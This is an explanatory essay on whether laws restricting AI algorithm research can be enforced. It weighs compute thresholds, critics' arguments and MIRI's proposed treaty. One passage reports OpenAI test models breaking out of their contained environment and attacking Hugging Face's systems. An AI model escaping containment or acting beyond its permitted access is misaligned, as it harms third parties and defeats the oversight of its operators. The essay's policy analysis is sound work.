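# Regulating small AI research teams: can rules on algorithms be enforced?

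## What a rule on AI research could target

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation includes the laws, treaties and official standards that govern how people build and use AI systems. Much of it concerns particular harms. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills that US state legislators introduced in 2025 and almost 150 that became law, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decision software. Some proposals would intervene at an earlier stage by restricting research into new algorithms, meaning methods for building, training or running an AI system, such as a network design or training procedure.

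Opinion on such proposals falls into three camps. The first would leave research alone and regulate what people do with AI, because methods are knowledge and knowledge spreads. The second would ban, license or monitor research that makes AI more capable, because better methods could eventually make dangerous systems possible on ordinary hardware. The third would place duties only on the largest developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The European Union, California and New York already have laws on frontier developers, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains.

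Whether a rule can cover a few AI researchers without covering everyone who writes software depends largely on which stage of AI development it regulates.

### From an idea to a product

A new AI system starts with an idea about method, which can come from one person or a few colleagues at a university, in a start-up, inside a large company or at home. The only physical trace may be some notes, a few messages and a short piece of code, all easy to copy. Curl and Rozenshtein contrast algorithms and data, which people easily copy and share, with computer chips, which are "excludable" because nobody else can use a chip while one user keeps it fully busy.

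The same people then try the idea on a small model. In a training run, a computer feeds examples to a neural network, a set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. After each mistake, it adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. A small run may need one machine with a few chips for some hours or days, and the researchers can own the machine or rent it from a cloud company. The run leaves log files and perhaps a rental record, which look much like those of any other computing job.

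*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of this work for Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion weights that the Paris laboratory Kyutai developed over nine months. It draws on the logs of 3,534 training runs. About 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the computing, and the other 3,000 or so used the rest. The study separates research, which it describes as free experimentation with designs and training techniques, from development, the more orderly search for good settings before the final training. Anyone drafting a rule on "research" will have to consider this distinction, even though the same people do both on the same machines.

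A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers repeat the test at larger sizes before they commit to an expensive run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that people in the field often call these experiments "derisking runs". A laboratory with little hardware can still invent new methods, but testing them at scale often takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with two well-known methods, MLA and GRPO, and counts it among the companies short of computing. Companies or well-funded institutes usually do the large-scale testing, which shows up in large cloud bills and in clusters of chips that draw noticeable power.

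Most of the computing in AI research goes into experiments rather than final training runs. For Moshi, training the final models took under 4% of the total, while design and tuning took 71%. Experiments seem to take a larger share when the approach is new. The fairly standard language model inside Moshi used about 6.5 times as much computing in total as its final run, while the main model, which took a new approach, used about 40 times as much. Moshi is a single project, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same tendency at three companies. Final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and over slightly later periods 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese firms that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The final runs' share of the actual calculations is probably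 higher than their share of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

The full training run is the stage that outsiders can see. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, its main phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a small number of companies do it. Their data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks the largest sites using satellite images and building permits. In late May 2026 the largest, Meta's Prometheus, had computing capacity equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months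 since August 2024.

A training run produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can use the model without repeating the training. Developers usually refine the model further, which takes less computing and more human labour than the initial run. Some then keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, and they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

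The last possible target is the product. A company combines one or more models with an interface, content filters and other tools, and offers the resulting system to users. GPT-5 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around several models. By this stage there are public traces, such as a website, customers and contracts. The distinction between model and system matters legally because the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the providers of each, although *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that policy documents often don't clearly define "model".

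### Six targets and one discovery

At these stages, a legislator could attach a duty to any of six things: knowledge of a method, research, the training run, the organisation doing the work, the finished model, or its use. To see how these differ, suppose that three people discover a training procedure that reaches the same result with half the computing. They have ten pages of notes and some code, and they have tested the procedure for a week on a rented machine with eight H100s.

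| Target of the rule | What the three would have to do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Show the paper to an official before publishing it, or keep the method secret; under the strictest version, destroy their notes |
| Research activity | Obtain a licence before the first experiment, or abandon the project; keep logs for inspectors |
| Training runs | Nothing while their runs stay under a set size; report a larger run or ask permission for it |
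| Organisations | Nothing if they work independently; if a large developer employs them, follow the safety procedures that the law demands of that company |
| Finished models | Nothing on account of the method; test or register a model they have trained, if its abilities bring it within the rule |
| Uses | Nothing, unless they put a system to a regulated use such as screening job applicants |

Only a rule on knowledge or on research activity is certain to cover the three researchers from the start. Either rule would also cover many other people. A rule on knowledge would apply to a student who learned the same things by reading their paper, and a rule on research activity would apply to an engineer who ran the same experiment on a spam filter.

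A rule on training runs would probably never apply to small research teams, because they can't carry out a full run. But if a team discovered a procedure that halved the computation needed, it would change how the rule works for everyone else. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure in a 2023 US executive order that the next administration repealed in January 2025. A company whose model used to need 1.6 × 10^26 operations could use the new procedure to train an equally capable model with 0.8 × 10^26 and stay under the threshold.

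A rule could also target organisations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, distinguishes this "entity-based" regulation from rules on models and rules on uses, and proposes it for companies at the frontier. Under such a rule, three people with a discovery would have legal duties while working at a large laboratory, but none after resigning to work on their own. A drafter may see this as a gap or as the purpose of the rule, depending on how much harm three independent people could do.

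Curl and Rozenshtein sort the actors that AI law can address into seven groups: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, supporting platforms and end users. Three people who publish a method and train no large model do not fit easily into any of these groups. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that rules applied early in this chain tend to be blunt, because the people they bind do not yet know how anyone will use the result. For example, a restriction on advanced chips holds back medical research as much as weapons work. A restriction on a training procedure that improves every kind of model would have the same effect.

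### Compute, proxies and thresholds

Rules on training runs depend on a unit of measurement. "Compute" means the computing that a task uses, and people use the word both for a total amount of calculation and for the capacity of the hardware. The total comes in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Capacity comes in operations per second, or simply as a number of chips. Denain and Wu connect the total to money with a short formula:

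cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 chip has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves in practice. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour per chip, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, the three researchers' week on eight chips uses about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP and costs about $2,700. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 40,000 of these chips a little over three months and cost nearly $190 million.

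Legislators care about the harm a model will do, but nobody can measure that harm before the model exists, and risk rises gradually, with no natural point at which a duty should begin. A statute still has to make clear whom it covers. Legislators therefore choose a proxy, a quantity that officials can measure and that tends to rise and fall with the risk, and set a threshold on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. Such thresholds are common in other fields. US law places banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision, and it partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping records of workplace injuries.

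For AI, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of development (money or compute), the model (its score in a test of dangerous abilities) and its impact (how many people use it). These thresholds differ as much in when they can be measured as in how accurate they are. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can test the model only once it is trained and count its users only after release. A duty to take care during training therefore cannot depend on the number of users.

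Bommasani and colleagues advise against targeting rules by generic measures of company size, because DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a very influential model, and because even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could count as small by number of employees. A staff threshold would also cover a supermarket chain that is only trying out AI.

Training compute has become the usual target. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, and outsiders can verify it. They also call it an imperfect proxy that should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that compute is only a guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to its risk.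 A more efficient training procedure weakens the link between compute and capability, so the three researchers' discovery makes a compute rule less reliable even though the rule never applied to them.

Any proxy will misclassify some cases. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers people or things that do not pose the danger, and under-inclusive when it misses some that do. Over-inclusion can start with the definition of AI itself. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) examined one hundred official definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions broad enough to include a sundial. A rule meant to prevent chemical weapons would be under-inclusive if it covered only large language models, the kind behind chatbots. It would miss a drug-discovery model, cited in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment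 Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues), that produced 40,000 molecules with high predicted toxicity in under six hours on an in-house server.

A compute threshold meant to cover the three researchers has the same problem. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 70,000 times the compute they used in their week of experiments. Lowering it to 10^21 would cover them, but also anyone else who runs eight such chips continuously for five days, whether to develop a new training method or to teach a model to read X-rays.

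## The case that rules on algorithms cannot be enforced

Most critics of rules on AI research accept rules on how people use AI, and some want more of them. They object to rules that apply earlier, while someone is working out a method or training a model. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, considers rules on use workable and rules on development much less so. He notes that governments are already writing rules on use for areas such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. He thinks that speaking of "regulating AI" as a single task makes rules on development look more feasible than they are.

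The objection that rules on algorithms cannot be enforced is about ten years old. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* called AI research "discreet, diffuse, discrete, and opaque". The research needs little visible infrastructure, the people doing it may live far apart, the parts of a system may come from separate projects, and outsiders can't easily see how the result works. Critics have since developed at least four arguments from different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

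### Nothing for inspectors to find

To enforce a ban, officials need some sign that distinguishes forbidden work from permitted work. Koonin argues that AI development produces no such sign, and that the controls that partly succeeded elsewhere depended on one. He ranks three technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them.

Limits on nuclear weapons are relatively easy to enforce. A country that wants these weapons has to build enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites can photograph, and its tests leave seismic and atmospheric traces. It also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure and count. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded inspectors for a time. Limits on biological weapons are harder to enforce than those on nuclear weapons, but easier than rules on algorithms. A good laboratory and the right expertise may be enough to make a biological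 weapon, but companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for sequences from known pathogens. Large trials need human or animal subjects, and a government that vaccinated its own population before an attack might reveal its plans.

AI is among the harder technologies to control. A data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that handles advertising or weather forecasts. The basic methods are in published papers, and anyone who has a file of weights can copy it in seconds. Anyone with a credit card and a cloud account can start work from a bedroom. Koonin adds that AI is weakening the controls on biology, because it can help people design dangerous sequences that might not match any in the screening databases.

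This argument is much stronger for small projects than for large ones. The largest data centres are conspicuous enough for Epoch AI to track, although Koonin writes that AI gives international inspectors no facility to visit. Chips offer some control too. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* agrees that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, but calls computing power the closest analogue and notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips. Neither fact helps much with the three researchers, whose week on eight rented chips looks like any other computing job. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, finds that existing detection measures work poorly for small facilities, but leaves open whether better methods could solve the problem.

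Koonin also doubts that governments would stick to a rule even if they could verify it. A country that holds back its own developers gives up military and economic advantages, and the temptation to cheat grows as AI becomes more useful in war. He draws a comparison with the climate agreements, where countries withdrew or quietly revised their targets when the costs became visible. In his view, open democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states did so only when it suited them, so a treaty would mostly restrain the countries whose AI work is least worrying.

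Support at home would also be weak. Most countries could stay out of the nuclear arms race without their citizens noticing much loss. Limits on AI development, by contrast, would delay better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields, so oncologists and farmers would have as much reason to oppose them as software companies would. Many Americans distrust AI, but Koonin thinks they object mainly to its energy use and to how employers, police forces and media companies apply it, rather than to the US staying at the frontier. He concludes that no administration could keep limits on development in place indefinitely. If he is right, a rule on algorithms would be especially hard to sustain, because it would hold back medical models along with dangerous ones.

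### A scope that keeps growing

Suppose that officials could monitor every large developer. Some critics argue that the task would soon outgrow them:

1. A rule against a particular danger has to cover every AI system above some fixed level of power.
2. The cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly.
3. More companies, universities and countries can therefore reach it each year, and eventually they can do so without specialised chips.
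4. No clear boundary separates AI from other software, so the regulator has no natural place to stop.

A rule that begins with a handful of companies could therefore end up covering most software and hardware. The critics add that regulators tend to widen their powers even when neither the technology nor public opinion has changed.

For the second step, the critics cite a fall in the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions, of roughly tenfold a year over the past four years, within a range of three to thirty. The cost of training a model that can answer them need not fall at the same rate. A company may train a large model at great expense and then use its outputs to train a small one that answers nearly as well, a technique called distillation. Answers become much cheaper, but the large model costs as much to create as before. The tenfold figure therefore bears most directly on a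 rule about who may run powerful AI. For a rule on research or training, the relevant figure is the compute that a developer needs.

That figure is less certain, but it is also falling fast. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, about 70,000 times what the three researchers used, would need only their week of computing in about ten years. At the fastest rate, that would take less than three years. Both calculations assume the trend continues through the whole 70,000-fold reduction, which is a long extrapolation. Still, *The Closing Window* largely concedes the critics' point, although it favours restraint. Governments would have to keep lowering their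 thresholds, and controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A legislator could try to avoid this growth by regulating only the most capable systems and exempting each level of capability once better systems exist. The critics answer that this makes sense only if the danger comes solely from the strongest systems, perhaps because those can keep weaker ones in check. They also think the scope would grow anyway if the rule held the leaders back, because other developers would catch up with the permitted maximum and need supervision too. Many of them would be abroad, so the regime would need a global regulator with power to compel governments, which countries have rarely agreed to create.

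The risk that followers would catch up is a good argument against a pause or a cap on capability. A duty to test models and report the results would slow the leaders only slightly, so the argument is much weaker against it.

### Another method will do

Researchers can also respond to a rule by switching techniques. Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, argues that AI is a loose collection of techniques, and that researchers have often reached similar performance on a task with very different ones. They have solved planning problems with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves, and with evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best of many attempts. They can replace transformers, the network design behind current language models, with recurrent networks, an older design, and get comparable results. Nobody knows which technique will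 produce the next advance, so a law against one will lead researchers to reach the same capability with another.

Togelius, a computer scientist, argues that developers could get around proposed restrictions on models with more than a certain number of weights. They could build a system from many small models that communicate, or spread the work over many computers. They could also keep much of what the system needs in ordinary text or databases, which a count of weights would not include.

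Developers have since found a way around limits on training compute too. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that they can reach frontier capabilities without more training compute by using more compute when a model answers a question. For example, the model might reason through the problem at length, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. A threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute used this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the same loophole, along with distillation, and quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

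The history that Togelius cites shows that alternatives often exist, but not that researchers will find them quickly or that they will be as cheap. Companies presumably chose transformers because these worked better for their purposes than earlier methods, and a ban on the best method known would leave people with the second best until they found something else, which might take a month or a decade. Togelius's argument is strongest against a rule that names a method. If a law banned only the three researchers' procedure, they could look for another way to save the same amount of computing. A rule on all large training runs, whatever their design, would cover many of the substitutes but also more harmless work.

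### Power in few hands

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, raises an objection that would remain even if enforcement worked. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier models. Howard starts from the premise that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm. He concludes that a regulator who wants to guarantee safety must stop the public from using the model directly and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

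The company's own staff would still have the full model. They could study it, modify it and use it to build better ones, so their lead over everyone else, including the government that regulates them, would grow. Licences would make it harder for new companies to compete. Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, this concentration of power would itself be a grave danger, and people would try to get that power through theft, bribery or rising through the licensed companies. Outside experts in computer security and biology would not have access to the best models, which they might have used to prepare defences.

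Howard made a narrower version of the argument a year later in *Politicians can't change math* (2024), which examined SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed later that year. By his account, the bill would have made developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even if someone changed up to 25% of its weights. Anyone who downloads a model can change its weights, and Howard says that changing fewer than 0.1% of them can transform its behaviour. A developer who published weights could therefore never honestly certify this, although the bill's sponsor said that open-source developers would be able to comply. Howard compares the requirement to holding a microwave manufacturer liable for ovens that other people have rebuilt. He concludes that politicians must choose between assurance that models can't cause harm and access for people outside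 the big technology companies.

### Small teams and large developers

The difficulty of detection mainly affects rules on small teams. National self-interest and the loss of benefits would weaken any serious limit on AI development, whoever it covered, but they would be much less of an obstacle to a duty to keep records. Substitution, or switching to another method, undermines a rule that names a method, whatever the size of the team. But a large laboratory that switches methods still has the same data centre, which a rule could cover instead.

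Howard objects to licences for the largest developers. By his reasoning, a licence for small teams would be even worse, because it would burden those developers' potential competitors. According to the expanding-scope argument, a rule written for a few giant companies will have to cover small teams after some years, and officials will then face all the detection problems they avoided at the start.

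### Imperfect rules and useless rules

Some people break every law, and legislators still consider many laws worthwhile. A rule on AI research would be worth having if it prevented or delayed enough dangerous work to justify obstructing some harmless work. The critics sometimes skip this comparison and conclude that because some people would evade the rule, it would be pointless or would require a police state.

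Togelius writes that "any kind of effective AI regulation would need to regulate personal computing". AI methods can run on any laptop or phone, he reasons, so an agency would have to monitor every such device, which he rightly calls draconian. This follows only if "effective" means that nobody can get around the rule. A law that applied only to cloud providers, universities and companies would miss a hobbyist at home, but it could still stop three researchers who rent their machine and hope to publish their results.

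Howard's argument is similar. He points out that volunteers could connect their home computers to train a model together, as they have done for scientific projects such as Folding@home, and that gamers own the same kind of chips that AI developers use. He infers that only surveillance of all computers and the bombing of illegal data centres could "ensure" compliance. The choice he presents between assurance and open access also depends on how much assurance the law demands. Nobody can guarantee that a published model will be harmless after modification, but a developer can test how easily a modified version becomes dangerous and take reasonable care before publishing.

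Koonin is more careful, but his standard is inconsistent. He grants that nuclear controls slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it, and he calls the Chemical Weapons Convention "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". Yet he dismisses a comprehensive AI treaty as futile, partly because countries would violate it. His better reason is that if careful laboratories obeyed a rule and reckless ones did not, 95% compliance might remove far less than 95% of the danger.

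How much evasion matters depends on the kind of harm. If a single hidden team could cause a catastrophe, even a little evasion could defeat the rule. If the danger comes from many developers each taking too little care, partial compliance reduces it roughly in proportion.

An imperfectly enforced rule might also delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so the delay would be no longer than that. To extend it, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then approve each new release, and perhaps limit the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say in advance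 where they would stop. They also call the strategy brittle, since a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it. They still see some value in a few months' delay, and accept that early testing of new models could give defenders time to prepare.

People on the other side of the debate have studied the same weakness and reached a different conclusion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps on computing would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, but warns against concluding that the progress cannot be managed. It suggests combining caps with other measures, such as legal frameworks. Supporters of the expanding-scope argument also concede that a bad enough danger can justify risking an unreliable and damaging remedy. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the danger. Togelius believes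 that AI poses no credible existential threat, so he finds almost any intrusion excessive. Someone who takes the threat seriously could accept all his claims about evasion and still support the rule.

### What the critics would do instead

The critics' main alternative is to regulate uses of AI. Howard would punish people who use AI for election interference, deepfakes or discriminatory screening of job applicants. He would also consider making developers responsible for how others use their unmodified models. He would require people to disclose when they connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks before some kinds of connection. Togelius would regulate products according to their purpose, so that a credit-scoring system and a cancer-diagnosis system would each face rules suited to their risks.

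Another option is to regulate partly through lawsuits. Scherer proposed limited liability for companies whose systems an agency had certified. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but would face much stricter liability for harm. This avoids the need to find forbidden research. It works less well for a small team, because three people can't pay for a disaster that costs billions, and the threat of a lawsuit may not make them much more careful.

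Koonin wants frontier AI companies to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show them in confidence to a designated government body, which could require the companies to fix problems. He sees merit in a proposal to supervise AI companies as examiners supervise banks, but notes that banks depend on charters, deposit insurance and the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model. The transparency requirement is still a rule on development, so Koonin objects to attempts to prevent AI development rather than to every duty on developers.

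His other recommendations follow from his belief that capable AI will arrive whatever any one country does. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier, and opposes any regulation that slows Western developers without slowing others equally. He would limit international agreements to narrow subjects where rivals might have a shared interest, such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons or AI attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wants public money for interpretability research, which studies what a neural network has learned and how it will behave, because progress could make later oversight easier.

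Several critics emphasize resilience most, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan take computer security as their model. When the internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and tested and repaired software faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years. Attackers could download these tools freely, but defenders had better access to the systems under test and used the tools routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while teenagers could take down major websites. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk unless governments invest in defending them.

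One objection to relying on rules on use, liability and recovery is that they apply only once a dangerous system exists. Howard argued in 2023 that this was harmless because a model does nothing until someone uses it, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". An incident in the summer of 2026 counts against his view. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers tested unreleased models on cybersecurity challenges. The models looked for a way to get the answers online, broke out of the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Howard could answer that such a test is already a use, but a law on how laboratories run their tests would in effect regulate development. The incident is weaker support for rules on small teams or on algorithms, because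 it happened at a large company and the harm came from running a capable model without adequate controls.

In reply to the objection about timing, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can act before the dangerous system arrives. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can already screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to attempt the steps of an attack with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences before attackers do. These measures help whether an attacker's AI came from a large company or from three people with a rented machine, and even if the attacker used no AI. *Small models, big threats* (2026), which examines the risks of models that need little computing, recommends similar safeguards around raw materials and datasets, and recommends judging models by what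 they can do in tests instead of by the compute that went into them.

This is a good reply for attacks that have to pass through a laboratory or a supplier, but it is weaker where attack is much easier than defence. *Small models, big threats* notes that making and releasing a bioweapon may be far easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population, even if the defenders have much more computing power. DNA screening is a favourite example for Koonin, and for Kapoor and Narayanan, but Koonin also says AI is eroding it.

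Resilience also has a poor record. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and local institutions, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. The US federal government has done little so far. A fair comparison would therefore be between a research rule that some people evade and a resilience programme that governments may only partly build.

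Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes defences that don't depend on restricting access more valuable. They also take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation of systems helps build the next. This could weaken the case for relying on resilience, because defenders need time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says this framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such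 as recursive self-improvement.

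## The case for restricting AI research directly

People who want to restrict AI research agree with the critics that better methods will keep lowering the amount of computing a dangerous system needs. The critics expect any limit on computing to become either useless or so strict that it covers everyone's laptop. Supporters of research restrictions conclude that governments also have to slow the development of such methods.

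The most detailed version of this position comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The text revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

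Both drafts start from a pessimistic view of AI. Nobody can adjust a model's weights directly to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues think companies will probably build superintelligence before they know how to make it safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task.

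The proposal's supporters don't expect resilience to be enough. They think it very likely that AI will produce at least one technology with which attack is cheap and defence is infeasible. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. Readers who find this far-fetched will think the rest of the proposal disproportionate. Even if the danger is real, it remains an open question whether rules on research would work.

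### Why a limit on computing wears away

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), relied on limits on computing. Governments would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10^21. Miotti expected better algorithms to weaken both limits. His draft treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not ban research that produces it. Instead, governments would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold and lower it as methods improved.

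Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the limit in Miotti's ban would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP in a little over six years. The three researchers in the earlier example used slightly more than 10^21 FLOP in one week on eight rented chips. Threefold is the bottom of the range that *The Closing Window* cites, so the limit might have to fall much faster.

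The MIRI authors would therefore try to stop the decline itself. They argue that AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms, so if a government restricts only one, progress will continue through the other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds data as a third source of progress. On this view, a lasting halt has to cover all three.

Scher and colleagues see three ways continued research could defeat a limit on computing. The first is the steady threefold decline, though governments would at least have some warning that their limits were failing.

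The second is a sudden jump from a single idea. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The third is an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less computing than today's neural networks. The paper concedes that its agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded.

If any of these went far enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. MIRI's researchers doubt that governments could monitor people's own machines, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable anyway. Togelius used the prospect of an agency watching every laptop to argue against regulating AI development, but MIRI's researchers use it to argue for restricting research early, while dangerous systems still need large data centres.

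### The limits on training and chips

The agreement would combine its research rules with these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the code and data in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
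| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Linked chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s | The owner must keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban at 10^24 FLOP is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times that much computing to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the choice by the uncertainty over how much computing a dangerous system needs. With the separate limit on further training, governments could still stop people from making large changes to models whose weights are already public.

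The limit on chips supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP if run efficiently, and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. A group with an undeclared machine could do small training runs, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

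The two-year estimate assumes that methods don't improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a run started on the same 16 chips a year from now could match today's 10^24 run in eight months, and one started four years from now could do so in nine days. The research rules are meant to prevent this.

The limits on training and chips would support the research rules in turn. Inspectors would approve a training run above 10^22 FLOP only if it used methods on an official list, the AI Technique Whitelist. A team that secretly discovered a better method could not openly use it at scale. Scher points out that the team could still use it in a secret data centre.

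Online commenters have criticized the agreement's limits both as too strict and as too loose. One argued that the limit of 16 chips could safely be raised to 64, because the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe and 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years to match them. One of the agreement's authors replied that they disagreed mainly about the starting point, since MIRI wants to keep training runs below 10^24 FLOP, not just below the current frontier. Another commenter thought it possible that someone could build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. He wanted a plan that would never require a ban at that level, because he thought nobody could realistically enforce one.

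### What Article VIII would forbid

None of these limits would apply to the three researchers, whose eight chips and week of computing stay below all of them. Article VIII, on restricted research, might. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft has five categories of restricted research. The later agreement has four, with narrower wording:

| Subject | Book's draft treaty | MIRI agreement, November 2025 |
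|---|---|---|
| Methods | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable, or makes AI more efficient to develop or use | Better training methods for general-purpose AI that significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed |
| Spread-out training | Training across many sites, or on consumer hardware | Training across many sites that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or training designed to evade the limits |
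| Other approaches to AI | All research on approaches beyond machine learning | No separate category; restricted if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Chip manufacturing | Advances in making AI chips or their parts | The same |
| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |

Restrictions on the last two categories protect the monitoring of hardware. A data centre with more efficient chips needs less electricity and is easier to hide, and a new way of making chips could create a supply that nobody tracks.

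The first category matters most for small teams. In the book's draft, the "methods used to create frontier models" include network designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data, but not techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts. The three researchers' procedure halves the computing needed for training, so the draft would clearly restrict it if it worked on frontier models.

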